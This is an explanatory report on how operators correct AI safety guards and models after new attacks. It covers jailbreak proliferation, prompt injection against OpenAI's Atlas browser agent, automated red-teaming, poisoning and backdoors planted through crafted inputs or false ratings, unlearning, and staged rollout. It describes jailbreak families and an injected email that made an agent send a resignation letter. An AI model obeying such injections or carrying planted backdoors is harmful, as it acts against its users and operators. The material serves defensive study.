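*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Sangfor, a Chinese security company, instead retrains all 1.7 billion parameters of its guard from the base model in every round, using data kept from all earlier rounds. If a round goes badly, engineers return to the previous version, and nothing from the failed round carries over to the next. A round takes about 16 hours: two of human work to confirm and describe the attack, five to generate training data, three to check the data, and six to train on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Two of the six rounds the paper covers needed an extra training stage, which added eight hours. Sangfor's analysts used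 to spend 40 to 90 hours on each new threat. Because training takes only six of the 16 hours, a lighter method such as LoRA could not shorten the round by much more than a third.

Ming and colleagues also tried AdaptiveGuard on Sangfor's six threats. It was sometimes faster, but it ended with a lower F1 on all six. It never updated on the two misinformation threats. AdaptiveGuard detects prompts unlike its training data, and the misinformation prompts read like ordinary text. On the other four threats, its F1 was about 3 to 12 points below that of Sangfor's final version, even though it received all the training data Sangfor's system generated. Ming and colleagues were testing a rival to their own system, and Yang and colleagues designed AdaptiveGuard around a much smaller model, which may explain part of the gap.

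### From one jailbreak to a thousand

A guard trained on one jailbreak may learn only its wording. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed a remedy called jailbreak proliferation, which later systems have adopted. The method assumes that an operator can recognise a successful jailbreak only after the answer has gone out. A language model then summarises the jailbreak's strategy and writes new prompts that use the same strategy to ask for other harmful things.

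To test it, they built RapidResponseBench, which contains six families of jailbreak. In two, a second language model rewrites a prompt until it works or gradually steers a conversation towards a forbidden topic. The other four hide the request inside another task, tell the model that its rules have changed, fill the prompt with examples of a model complying, or encode the request. Each family also has an altered version that the defender never sees, such as one that uses a different cipher. The training set and the two test sets each use a different set of 100 harmful requests, so a guard can't do well by memorising topics.

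The attacks targeted the language models GPT-4o, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, each guarded by Llama Guard 2. Peng and colleagues generated up to 1,000 variants for each attack family and compared five ways of using them.

| Defence | How it uses the variants | How it did |
|---|---|---|
| Guard fine-tuning | Trains the guard on them, using LoRA | Best on both seen and altered attacks, with the smallest rise in refusals |
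| Text-matching rules | A language model writes a pattern for each one | Strong on seen attacks, much weaker on altered ones |
| Embedding classifier | Trains a simple classifier on numerical summaries of prompts | Also much weaker on altered attacks |
| Examples for the guard | Shows the guard the five most similar ones with each request | Lost less on altered attacks than the rules did |
| Defensive reminder | A language model writes a reminder to add to the user's prompt | Sometimes better on altered attacks, but gained little from more variants |

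With one observed example per attack family, guard fine-tuning cut the attack success rate by 99.6 percent on seen attacks and 93.6 percent on altered ones. Of every 1,000 previously successful attacks of each type, about four seen attacks and 64 altered ones would still succeed. An attacker who modestly changes a known jailbreak is therefore about 16 times as likely to succeed as one who reuses it, though still far less likely than before the correction.

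After fine-tuning without variants, the seen and altered attacks succeeded 12 percent of the time on average. With 1,000 attempts to generate variants per family, the rate fell to about 1.3 percent. Peng and colleagues made the dataset without variants just as large by repeating the observed jailbreak, so the improvement came from the variety of examples, not their number. Using a more capable model to write the variants also helped, though not steadily. The success rate was about 40 percent lower with the strongest model than with the weakest.

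### Why fine-tuning beat text-matching rules

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the text-matching rules. For each jailbreak and each variant, it produced a regular expression, a pattern that matches particular strings of characters. It had up to five attempts to find a pattern that matched the attack but none of a set of harmless prompts. The system then blocked any request that matched at least one pattern.

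A string pattern built from a few attack examples captures only the wording of those examples. If the attacker changes the cipher, none of the old strings appear, although the strategy is the same. Fine-tuning a guard model starts from a model that has already learned a good deal about what text means. A thousand variants of the attack that ask for different things have little in common except the strategy, so training on them rewards the guard for detecting it.

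This explanation is an inference, since Peng and colleagues didn't examine what the guard had learned, but their results fit it. Adding 1,000 variants roughly halved the attack success rate against the rules and cut it about ninefold against the fine-tuned guard. Rules therefore work better for containing attacks while the guard is training than as the correction.

### When the variants are wrong

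Generated variants can lose the harmful request they were meant to contain. In one case, Peng and colleagues' model was supposed to write a jailbreak asking for a bomb, but it wrote a prompt asking how to build an emergency warning device from household items. If that prompt enters the training set labelled as an attack, it teaches the guard to block a reasonable request.

Sangfor's system starts from at least 30 examples of an attack and a written description, which three language models expand into about 4,000 samples, half harmful and half harmless. If the attack is a new way of disguising harmful requests, the system works out the rules of the disguise and applies them to ordinary harmful requests from ten categories. Otherwise the guard might learn that the disguise is dangerous only when the topic is, say, drugs. Another program then checks each label against the description and sends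 mistakes back for repair.

Between April and June 2026, this process produced working corrections for 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language with little text to train on. The models that generate the data write such languages badly, and Sangfor's analysts took over after two failed rounds. An attacker therefore benefits from choosing a language that the defender's tools handle poorly.

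The bank could do the same by varying the amounts, shops and times in the 40 confirmed purchases while keeping the delivery address shared by many cards, which marks them as fraud. It would need to be more careful than a chatbot's operator, because people can read a generated prompt and judge whether it is harmful, but nobody can tell by looking at a made-up row of payment data whether it resembles fraud or an honest purchase.

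### Keeping legitimate requests and older attacks in the mix

If every training example is an attack, a guard can get a perfect score by blocking everything. Peng and colleagues therefore matched their 5,000 to 6,000 attacks with an equal number of harmless prompts from a collection written by real ChatGPT users. After training, they adjusted the guard's threshold so that the system refused the same share of prompts in the training data as before. This stops a correction from looking good merely because the guard has become stricter. Refusals of other harmless prompts from the collection rose only slightly. They note, however, that Llama Guard had probably never trained on this collection, so the small increase may partly reflect the guard getting used to these particular users.

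The most useful harmless examples closely resemble the attack. When Sangfor's guard had to learn to block requests for help with gambling, every harmless example was also about gambling, such as a request for material that discourages it. If the harmless examples had been ordinary prompts about cooking or travel, the guard could have learned to block the whole topic of gambling. Qi and colleagues likewise disguise harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, so that the guard can't treat a disguise as proof of bad intent. Their guard caught an average of 95 percent of harmful prompts on nine benchmarks and passed nearly all the harmless ones on six.

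Retraining also has to include older data. Training changes parameters that the guard uses for every kind of request, so if the new data contain no examples of an older attack, those changes can weaken the guard against it. Suppose a correction raises the share of a new attack that a guard catches from 10 to 95 percent but lowers the share of older attacks it catches from 95 to 85 percent. With 200 new attacks and 3,000 old ones a day, the guard stops 170 more of the new and 300 fewer of the old. It therefore stops 130 fewer attacks a day overall, but a test on the new attack alone would show only the improvement.

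Training only on the examples that the current guard gets wrong can save time, but those examples may be mostly harmful or mostly harmless. Ming and colleagues tested this approach in two of Sangfor's rounds, counting an example as hard if the current guard misjudged it at least once in eight tries or was unsure of its answer. In the gambling round, the guard let most harmful requests through, so the hard examples were mostly harmful. In the role-play round, it blocked two-thirds of harmless requests, so the hard examples were mostly harmless.

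| Training data | Gambling: attacks caught | Gambling: harmless requests blocked | Role-play: attacks caught | Role-play: harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 42.6% | 17.8% | 97.4% | 66.9% |
| Hard examples only | 89.9% | 8.8% | 89.4% | 3.1% |
| All 4,000 examples | 96.9% | 2.0% | 97.6% | 1.4% |
| Hard examples and some easy ones | 98.9% | 1.5% | 97.7% | 1.7% |

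In the role-play round, training on hard examples alone fixed most of the false positives but lowered the share of attacks the guard caught from 97.4 to 89.4 percent. Piet and colleagues saw a milder version of this loss when they retrained their jailbreak detector on only its least certain examples. The last row of the table adds easy examples, with proportionally more from the side that the old guard handled well. With 2,740 examples in one round and 2,235 in the other, this mix matches the results of training on the full dataset. When Ming and colleagues reversed those proportions in the gambling round, the guard blocked 8 percent of harmless requests, so it matters which easy examples engineers keep.

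Sangfor's guard forgot almost nothing over six rounds. The final version's F1 on each new threat was within 0.6 points of its score when it first learned that threat, although the score on the first threat dipped by 1.4 points along the way. On six public benchmarks of general safety, the final version beat the original on five and scored 0.24 points lower on the other. One benchmark score dropped by four points in the fourth round but later recovered.

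These scores cover only known attacks. In the role-play round, the extra training stage raised the guard's F1 on the new threat from 93.5 to 98.4 and improved it on every earlier threat. But the same stage lowered F1 from 73.2 to 68.7 on a mathematical disguise that the guard had not yet trained on. An operator would normally miss such a loss, because it has no test for an attack it hasn't seen.

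### Anthropic's test on later attacks

The attacks in RapidResponseBench came from published software, but in May 2025 Anthropic reported a test on about 16,000 prompts from people who had tried to break an early version of its Constitutional Classifiers. The company sorted the prompts by date, generated variants of those in the first half, trained a classifier on them, and tested it on the second half. The attack success rate fell from 11 percent to 0.53 percent.

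Splitting the data by date makes this a fairer test than splitting it at random. People who find a promising jailbreak tend to try it many times with small changes. A random split would put some of those attempts in the training data and near copies of them in the test set. A split by date tests the classifier on attacks people came up with later, which it would also have to handle in production.

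Some of the advantage remains, however. The second half probably includes later attempts by some of the same people, on the same questions and against the same system. More importantly, the attackers were targeting the old classifier and never had the chance to respond to the corrected one. The test is therefore good evidence that a correction stops attacks already in circulation, but weaker evidence of how long it would keep working once attackers started probing it.

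This correction also raised the share of blocked biology questions from 17.9 to 21.5 percent. Peng and colleagues had found only a slight increase on everyday ChatGPT prompts. The difference makes sense, because advanced biology questions resemble requests for help with a biological weapon much more often than everyday prompts do. An operator who measures false positives only on average traffic will miss most of the harm, which falls on a small group of legitimate users. Anthropic expected that generating more harmless examples from advanced biology would fix the problem, but it didn't report trying this. Sangfor's gambling round suggests that this approach can work, at least for a narrower topic.

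Peng and colleagues warned that attackers who knew about the method might exploit it. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *Rapid Poison*, where attackers who controlled 1 percent of the training data could make the guard misjudge most of the inputs they chose.

### OpenAI's loop for the Atlas browser agent

All the corrections so far begin with an attack that someone else has carried out, but OpenAI tries to find the attack first. In October 2025 it launched ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type for the user. The agent is therefore exposed to prompt injection from any page or email it opens. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company looks for such attacks and trains the agent to resist them.

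OpenAI trained a language model to act as the attacker using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outcomes instead of showing it correct answers. The attacker writes a possible injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the browser agent against it and returns everything the agent did, including its private reasoning. The attacker then revises the injection and tries again several times before submitting a final version. Seeing the agent's reasoning gives OpenAI's attacker an advantage over real attackers, who can't see it.

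OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that still work. This adversarial training changes the main model rather than a guard. The attacks also reveal weaknesses in monitoring and other safeguards around the model, which engineers can fix separately. In December 2025, after the attacker had found a new class of injections, OpenAI released a retrained agent to all Atlas users. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, but an email planted in the user's inbox caused the agent to send the user's boss a resignation letter instead. After the update, according to The Decoder, the agent detected the injection and asked the user what to do.

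One demonstration can't show how much safer the agent became. OpenAI's post didn't report attack success rates from before or after the update, how often the new agent wrongly ignored legitimate instructions, whether it got worse at ordinary tasks, or how long OpenAI took to release the correction after discovering an attack. OpenAI did acknowledge that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, quoted the security researcher Charlie Eriksen, who argued that automated searches can catch obvious failures, but the underlying problem will remain until there are clearer limits on what an agent may do and whose instructions it should follow.

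### What OpenAI measured in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI presented a stronger attacker called GPT-Red. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) explain in *GPT-Red* that models trained on small collections of attacks quickly learn to resist those patterns but stay vulnerable to others. They therefore trained GPT-Red against several defending models that were learning at the same time. GPT-Red earned a reward when an attack succeeded, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. The researchers used several defenders because, in early experiments with only one, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks.

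OpenAI then added GPT-Red's attacks to GPT-5.6's ordinary training tasks. The ordinary tasks serve the same purpose as the harmless and older examples in a guard's training data, on a much larger scale. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) states that normal capabilities were unaffected and that the company checked for excessive refusals, but gives no figures for either.

Measured robustness varies widely with the test. GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of GPT-5.6, failed on only 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct injections, which arrive in the chat itself. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks hidden in content that an agent reads succeeded 3.77 percent of the time on average. In harder tests, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half, and they withheld some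 datasets and the whole field of coding agents from its training. It resisted more than half of the attacks, and 89 percent at best. This is a large improvement on attacks it had never met, but at least one in ten still worked.

Even a 3.77 percent success rate is high when an attacker can try repeatedly. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 54 percent chance (1 − 0.9623^20) of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Real attackers would probably succeed less often. In a test against the older GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a working attack in 84 percent of scenarios, while human experts found one in 13 percent. The test of GPT-5.6 also left out the other safeguards that surround the model in production. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that the newer GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13 percent of indirect injections (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*).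 With failure rates like these, an agent still needs limits that don't depend on its training. Atlas, for example, is designed to ask the user before it sends an email or completes a purchase.

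## When the attacker supplies the training data

To stop the gift-card fraud, the bank has to train on payments the thief made. Most corrections similarly rely on data collected during an attack, which come partly from the attacker. Almeida recommends automating retraining so that each new version learns from the latest attempts to exploit the model. An attacker who expects this can design those attempts to influence what the next model learns. The attacker may want to get particular inputs past the system or, as Biggio and Roli note, to make it unusable for legitimate users. Possible methods include false labels, crafted inputs and a flood of alerts that provokes harmful retraining.

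### False labels and user reports

Many operators let users supply labels. Customers report bots that a detector missed, email readers mark messages as spam, and chatbot users click thumbs up or thumbs down. An attacker can open an account and supply false labels. A shop owner could dispute legitimate purchases at a rival's shop until the fraud model starts blocking the rival's customers.

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of attack on language models in *LLM Hypnosis*. They assumed that the attacker can write prompts and rate answers but can't write the answers. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and reply with either a true statement or a false one, such as the claim that an animal called a wag lives in the African jungle. The attacker then gives the false statement a thumbs up and the true one a thumbs down. Later, the operator trains the model on everyone's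 ratings.

With 200 malicious ratings in a training set of 2,000, a small open model called Zephyr-7B chose the false statement in 51 percent of multiple-choice questions, up from 5 percent. Adding "What is a Wag?" to the coin-flip prompt raised the rate to 65 percent. The attack was much weaker on open questions about the invented animals or false news, where the model gave false answers only 16 percent of the time even with 5,000 malicious ratings out of 10,000. The attack was more effective on code. After 200 malicious ratings, 60 percent of the model's answers to open programming tasks left out a security check.

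### Crafted inputs

An attacker can also poison a model with correctly labelled data. Suppose someone sends a chatbot hundreds of harmless questions that all end with the same odd phrase. The operator labels them harmless and uses them to train its guard classifier, which may learn to associate the phrase with harmless messages. A jailbreak that ends with the phrase is then more likely to get through. A hidden weakness that appears only with a secret cue is called a backdoor, and ordinary tests usually miss it because they don't contain the cue.

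A backdoor may need few examples. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included documents in which gibberish followed a secret phrase. With 250 of these documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the phrase, while 100 were too few. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text.

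Researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a finished model to refuse harmful requests unless a secret phrase followed them. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and adding more clean data made little difference. An operator therefore can't rely on a large training set to protect the model.

### Provoked retraining

*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) describes attackers who inject data that imitate drift. A few scattered false examples can slow a model's adjustment to real changes. A large, coherent group of them looks like a new pattern and can set off a drift detector, so the operator replaces a working model with one trained partly on the attacker's data.

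The attack does harm even if analysts recognise every fake. Suppose they can check 200 alerts a day and normally receive 200. If an attacker causes another 800 and the analysts pick at random, they will check only about 40 of the original 200. An attacker might also provoke a retraining run and start the real attack during the cooldown that follows.

An attacker can also avoid triggering an alarm. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) shows that data can change in ways that common detectors miss, so the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the data are safe to train on.

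### A fraud model that retrains every night

Suppose a payments company retrains its fraud model every night and labels every undisputed payment as legitimate. For simplicity, assume the model estimates the risk of a small gift-card purchase as the share of such purchases labelled as fraud, and blocks them if that share is at least 20 percent. The data contain 100 honest purchases and 40 that cardholders have disputed. The estimate should be 40/140, or 29 percent, so the new model should block these purchases.

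But the thief has also made 90 purchases through one customer account, using stolen cards whose owners haven't noticed yet, so the training program labels all 90 as legitimate. The estimate falls to 40/230, or 17 percent, and the new model keeps approving gift cards. The next day's fraud adds more false labels to the following night's training data.

Now suppose the company limits each account to 1 percent of the training weight among similar payments. The thief's 90 purchases together count as only about 1.4, and the estimate is 28 percent, so the model blocks gift cards as it should. If the thief has k accounts and each reaches a cap of c, the estimate is

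estimated risk = 40/140 × (1 − k·c)

With a 1 percent cap, the thief needs 31 accounts instead of one to bring the estimate below 20 percent. The cap has to apply to similar payments, because the 90 purchases make up only 0.009 percent of a training set of a million payments, and a 1 percent cap on the whole set would have no effect. The company should also exempt confirmed fraud from the cap. Otherwise, 40 confirmed frauds from one account would count for almost nothing.

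### Defences before training

Operators need several defences because each misses some attacks. They should start by recording which account sent each training example, who labelled it, and which programs have changed it since. If an account turns out to be malicious, engineers can remove everything it contributed. But the record doesn't prove that an example is free of poison, and an attacker who takes over a customer's account inherits its good history. An attacker can also breach a server and add poison after a filter has checked the data but before training begins, as Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) point out in *Poison Forensics*. Engineers can detect such changes by computing a fingerprint of the dataset when they check it and again when training starts, then comparing the two.

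Quarantine keeps data from an incident out of automatic training until someone has reviewed it. Analysts can release confirmed attack examples first, so that an urgent correction does not have to wait for the rest. Quarantine misses poisoned data that arrived before anyone knew about the incident, and a patient attacker will send it early. An attacker who keeps setting off alerts may also cause so much data to be held in quarantine that the model cannot keep up with ordinary drift.

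Labels should come from someone the attacker can't influence, such as a cardholder or an analyst who hasn't seen the user's report. If the payments company had required confirmation before labelling a payment as legitimate, the thief's 90 purchases would have stayed out of the training data. A detector that trains on its own labels, like the one in Piet and colleagues' jailbreak study, lacks this protection. Independent labels don't help against crafted inputs whose labels are correct, such as the harmless questions with an odd phrase.

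A cap on each source's weight fails when the attacker has many accounts or needs only a few examples. In one of Hillel and colleagues' tests, 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones led the model to choose false financial news 73 percent of the time, up from 34 percent before the attack. A cap of 1 percent per user would have let all 100 ratings through.

Engineers can also train a second model without the suspect data and look for inputs on which the two models disagree. In the fraud example, the estimates would be 17 and 29 percent, a gap that would quickly draw an analyst's attention to gift cards. Training a second model roughly doubles the computation required, and the two models can also disagree by chance. If the poison is in data that nobody suspected, both models will have learned from it. If the poison creates a backdoor, the models may agree on every test that lacks the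 secret cue.

None of these measures helps much if an intruder can edit the training data directly. The serving path receives requests from strangers, so its credentials should allow it only to add log entries and download released models. That way, someone who breaks into a serving machine can't change old labels or publish a new model. These restrictions don't stop an attacker from sending poisoned requests, which the serving path will still log. They also don't stop a dishonest labeller or someone who breaks into the offline path.

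### Tracing the poison

If poison gets through, the operator may first learn of it when the live model makes a strange mistake. Shan and colleagues developed an early method for tracing such a mistake back to the training data. It estimates how forgetting each example would change the model, then groups the examples into two clusters by that effect. It trains a copy of the model to forget one cluster by giving every possible answer equal probability on those examples, while preserving its answers on the rest. If the copy is at least as confident in the wrong answer as the original model, the method rules out that cluster as a cause of the mistake. It then divides the remaining examples again, and repeats the process until it can rule out no more.

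Shan and colleagues tested the method on six kinds of poisoning in image and malware classifiers. At least 98.4 percent of the examples it identified were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8 percent of the poisoned examples. Tracing an attack through 600,000 malware training examples took about an hour. Influence functions, an older technique that estimates the effect of each example separately, scored below 69 percent on both measures in one of the smaller tests. On a larger dataset, the influence function calculations hadn't finished after 15 days. The researchers attribute the technique's poor accuracy to many poisoned examples acting together, each with only a small effect.

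The method needs the full training data and an example of a mistake that the poisoning caused. An operator that deletes its logs after 30 days may have neither the data nor a way to identify its source. In the standard backdoor tests, poison made up 10 percent of the training data, far more than Souly and colleagues needed, so the results may not apply to large language models.

More recent work on tracing includes *Delta-Influence* (2024), which returns to influence functions to find poisoned examples before removing their effect. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) looks for malicious participants when many people or organisations train a shared model on their own data.

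### Why an ordinary rollback can fail

Restoring the last known good version doesn't help if that version was also trained on poisoned data. A model with a backdoor can work normally in production until someone gives it an input containing the secret trigger.

Suppose a company releases a new version every week, starting on 1 March. An attacker's first examples enter the training data on 3 March, and the resulting backdoor is in every version from 8 March onwards. The attacker first uses it on 20 April. Restoring the 12 April version would not help, because it predates the first use of the backdoor but still contains it. The company has to restore the 1 March version, if it still has it, and loses seven weeks of improvements, including corrections for other attacks.

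Restoring a clean model leaves the poison in the training data. Unless engineers pause retraining or clean the data, the next scheduled run can recreate the backdoor. Even Sangfor's guard, which starts from its base model in every round, would learn again from any poisoned data kept from earlier rounds.

### Retraining on cleaned data

Retraining without the poison is the most reliable repair if engineers have found all of it. In tests described in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, attackers manipulated 1 percent of the training data. Removing 80 percent of the manipulated examples and retraining from scratch didn't remove the harm. As Schoepf and Foster (2024) explain in *Potion*, the poison engineers miss puts the backdoor into the new model.

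The number of poisoned examples that remain probably matters more than the share removed. If an attacker plants 250 documents like those in Souly and colleagues' tests, removing 80 percent leaves 50, fewer than the 100 that failed to create a backdoor. If the attacker plants 2,000, removing 80 percent leaves 400, which is more than enough. Engineers who are unsure which data is poisoned should therefore remove too much rather than too little, such as everything from a suspect source, provided enough clean examples remain.

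### Removing poison without full retraining

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of chosen examples from a trained model using a fraction of the computation needed for retraining. Researchers developed it largely so that companies could honour requests to delete personal data, but it could also repair a poisoned model.

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier and on GPT-2, an early language model, fine-tuned to classify film reviews. They poisoned 1.5 to 2.5 percent of the image training data and a similar share of the training data in their main text tests. They gave each method a complete list of the poisoned examples, which operators rarely have, and allowed it up to 10 percent of the original training compute.

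One attack was designed to lower the image classifier's accuracy on all images. The table shows the classifier's accuracy after each of several methods had used its full compute budget. Retraining without the poisoned data gave 89.2 percent.

| Method | 750 poisoned images | 1,250 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 81.7% | 69.6% |
| More training on the clean data | 87.7% | 86.7% |
| SCRUB, which trains a copy to differ from the old model on the poison | 85.5% | 84.2% |
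| More training of the last layers only | 71.2% | 63.8% |
| Retraining the last layers from scratch | 49.9% | 43.3% |
| Gradient ascent, which reverses training on the poison | 10.0% | 10.0% |

More training on clean data undid most of the damage, while gradient ascent reduced the classifier's accuracy to that of random guessing among ten classes. But a repair that restores overall accuracy can leave a targeted attack in place. Pawelczyk and colleagues also tested poison that made the classifier misclassify one chosen image, and a backdoor in GPT-2 that changed how it classified reviews containing the word "Disney". More training on clean data typically failed to remove these attacks, even when the model performed well otherwise. No method completely removed every kind of poison, and methods that worked on images often failed on text.

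Most of the methods passed the usual check for unlearning, which estimates whether an example was in the training data. Pawelczyk and colleagues therefore added known random noise to some examples and measured whether the model still reflected that noise after unlearning. It did, so the usual check had overstated how well the methods worked.

Poison may be hard to remove for two reasons. It shifts a model's parameters further than ordinary examples do, so a small compute budget may not be enough to shift them back. It also shifts them in directions that training on clean data barely affects. Experiments with simpler models supported both explanations.

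Other results are more mixed. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) removed a simple backdoor when engineers had identified only 10 percent of the manipulated data. SSD weakens the parameters that matter much more to the manipulated data than to the other data. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested SSD against stronger attacks, and it didn't remove them completely. Schoepf and Foster improved SSD, reducing the average loss of accuracy from 5.68 to 1.41 percent.

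Reports from 2025 and 2026 still don't identify a dependable method. *MUBox* (2025) found that results varied widely with the type of attack and its setting. When the number of mislabelled images rose from 2,500 to 5,000, one method could no longer preserve the model's accuracy. According to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), existing methods get worse quickly when engineers identify less than 80 percent of the poison, and they fail against large-scale poisoning.

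Unlearning can also do harm. *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (2025) found that it could seriously degrade a model even without an elaborate attack. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) describes an attacker who plants a backdoor along with data that hides it, then asks the operator to delete that data. If the operator complies, the backdoor becomes more effective.

Deletion requests can also trigger retraining. In *Hard to Forget*, Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2021) studied an unlearning method that makes quick approximate updates and retrains from scratch when the possible error grows too large. In a test on handwritten digits, it handled 132 ordinary deletion requests between full retraining runs, but only about eight requests to delete data crafted by an attacker. The attack therefore undid most of the reduction in computation that unlearning was supposed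 to provide.

A bank that can retrain its fraud model overnight has little reason to take these risks. Unlearning is more attractive for a large language model, which costs far more to train from scratch. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data weakened one backdoor only slowly. An operator that knows the secret cue can block inputs containing it while preparing a repair. The operator should test the repaired model with both the original attack and ordinary requests, whatever repair method it uses.

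## Testing and releasing the corrected model

The bank's corrected fraud model is ready at nine on Thursday, but it doesn't take over all payments until noon on Friday. Engineers use those 27 hours to look for faults, first on stored data and then on live traffic. A candidate model that catches every gift-card thief can still be unfit for release because it blocks honest customers or won't load on the live servers.

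### Checks on stored data

Engineers start with the quickest check, whether the serving software can load the file. They confirm that the format is right, the features are in the expected order, and the size is within the live software's limits. The test should use a copy of the live program, because a separate checking tool may apply different rules. Size matters even below the limit because a restarting server has to download and load each of its models, and Uber's *Continuous Integration and Deployment for Machine Learning Online Serving and Models* explains that this makes restarts slower on servers holding many models. Many of Uber's older models no longer received traffic, so the company began to retire them automatically. An operator that does this should exempt the last known good version, or a rollback will have to wait for a download.

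Next, the bank uses the candidate model to score fraudulent gift-card purchases that it kept out of training, preferably ones made later in the attack and with cards that don't appear in the training data. It also replays past attacks to check whether the candidate still detects them.

The bank can run the candidate model on a sample of honest payments to measure how many it would wrongly block. If honest gift-card buyers make 1 percent of these payments and the candidate wrongly blocks an extra 5 percent of theirs, the overall false positive rate rises by only 0.05 percentage points. The bank should therefore set a separate false positive limit for customers whose payments most resemble the thief's.

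Averages are also misleading for speed. If a company processes a million payments a day, a model that usually answers in 40 milliseconds but takes more than 100 for one payment in 100 would miss a 100-millisecond deadline 10,000 times a day. The bank should decide what counts as a pass before it sees any results, because it will be tempted to accept a borderline candidate while the thief is still active.

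### A silent run beside the live model

Tests on stored data can't reveal every problem, so many operators next run the candidate in shadow mode, where it scores live requests but its scores have no effect. Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* reports that this step covers more than 75 percent of the company's critical online uses of machine learning.

*Ship to Production, Darkly* (Nugman, 2022) describes how the delivery company DoorDash tests a candidate fraud model in two steps before it makes real decisions. The candidate first scores 1 percent of traffic or less, while engineers look for timeouts and missing data and check that the live features match those used in training. They then raise the share to 100 percent to measure the model's performance and see whether the servers can carry the extra load. After these two steps, the candidate makes real decisions in an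 experiment against the old model.

The small first step matters because a silent run can do damage. In July 2019, Cloudflare released a firewall rule in "simulate" mode, which tests a rule on real traffic without blocking anything. Surfing Complexity's *Contributors, mitigators & risks* (2019) points out that simulated rules still ran on the same machines as enforced ones. A badly written search pattern in this rule used up the machines' processing capacity. According to Cloudflare (2019), visitors to any website on its network got an error page.

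Silent runs also leave some questions open. Disputes take weeks to show whether payments that only the candidate would have blocked were fraudulent, and they never show this for payments that only the live model blocked. A silent run also can't show how the thief will react to the candidate, which hasn't stopped any purchases yet. The quickest way to learn from a silent run is to have analysts review the payments on which the models disagree. If the models disagree on 0.05 percent of a million daily payments, they produce 500 cases a day, few enough for analysts to review at least a good sample.

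### How long each stage takes

During the staged rollout, engineers have to keep the candidate model at each share of traffic long enough to tell whether poor results come from a fault or from chance.

Take a service that receives 10 million requests a day, nearly all legitimate, and wrongly blocks 0.1 percent of them. Its engineers want to know if the new model doubles that rate to 0.2 percent. They accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the significance level) and want an 80 percent chance of noticing a real doubling (the power). If they compare two groups of equal size, one on each model, the standard approximation is

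requests per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p2 − p1)²

Here p1 and p2 are the old and new rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to 5 percent significance and 80 percent power. With p1 = 0.001 and p2 = 0.002, this gives

7.85 × 0.002995 / 0.000001 ≈ 23,500

On average, the new model would wrongly block 47 requests in its group and the old model about 24. The length of the stage depends on the share of traffic in each group. A smaller rise takes longer to detect, as the last column shows, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

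| Share of traffic on the new model | Requests per day | Time to detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% | Time to detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.11% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 5.6 hours | 16 days |
| 10% | 1 million | 34 minutes | 40 hours |
| 50% | 5 million | 7 minutes | 8 hours |

If the new model doubles the rate of wrongly blocked requests, the 1 percent stage wrongly blocks about 24 extra requests before the engineers can expect to notice. A full release would wrongly block an extra 10,000 a day. The engineers can shorten the first stage by comparing the 1 percent with all the remaining traffic instead of with a group of the same size. That gives them a very precise estimate of the old rate, so they need only about 10,000 requests on the new model, which take 2.4 hours to collect.

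In practice, the wait is often longer. Engineers who check the results every few minutes and stop at the first bad one will raise false alarms more than 5 percent of the time, unless they use a stricter test. Requests from the same customer tend to succeed or fail together, so 23,500 requests from 2,000 people provide less information than the formula assumes. Engineers also can't directly observe which requests were wrongly blocked. Software can count all blocked requests immediately, but a corrected model should block more because it catches more attacks. The bank could offer blocked customers a one-time code and treat those who enter it correctly as probably honest.

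Harm to small groups is especially hard to detect during a staged rollout. Detecting the rise in blocked biology questions after Anthropic's quick correction, from 17.9 to 21.5 percent, would take about 1,900 questions from each model. If a service receives 10,000 biology questions a day, only 100 of them reach the new model in a 1 percent stage, so detection would take 19 days. Engineers should test these groups before the rollout, when they can quickly run thousands of stored questions through the classifier.

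### Automatic rollback

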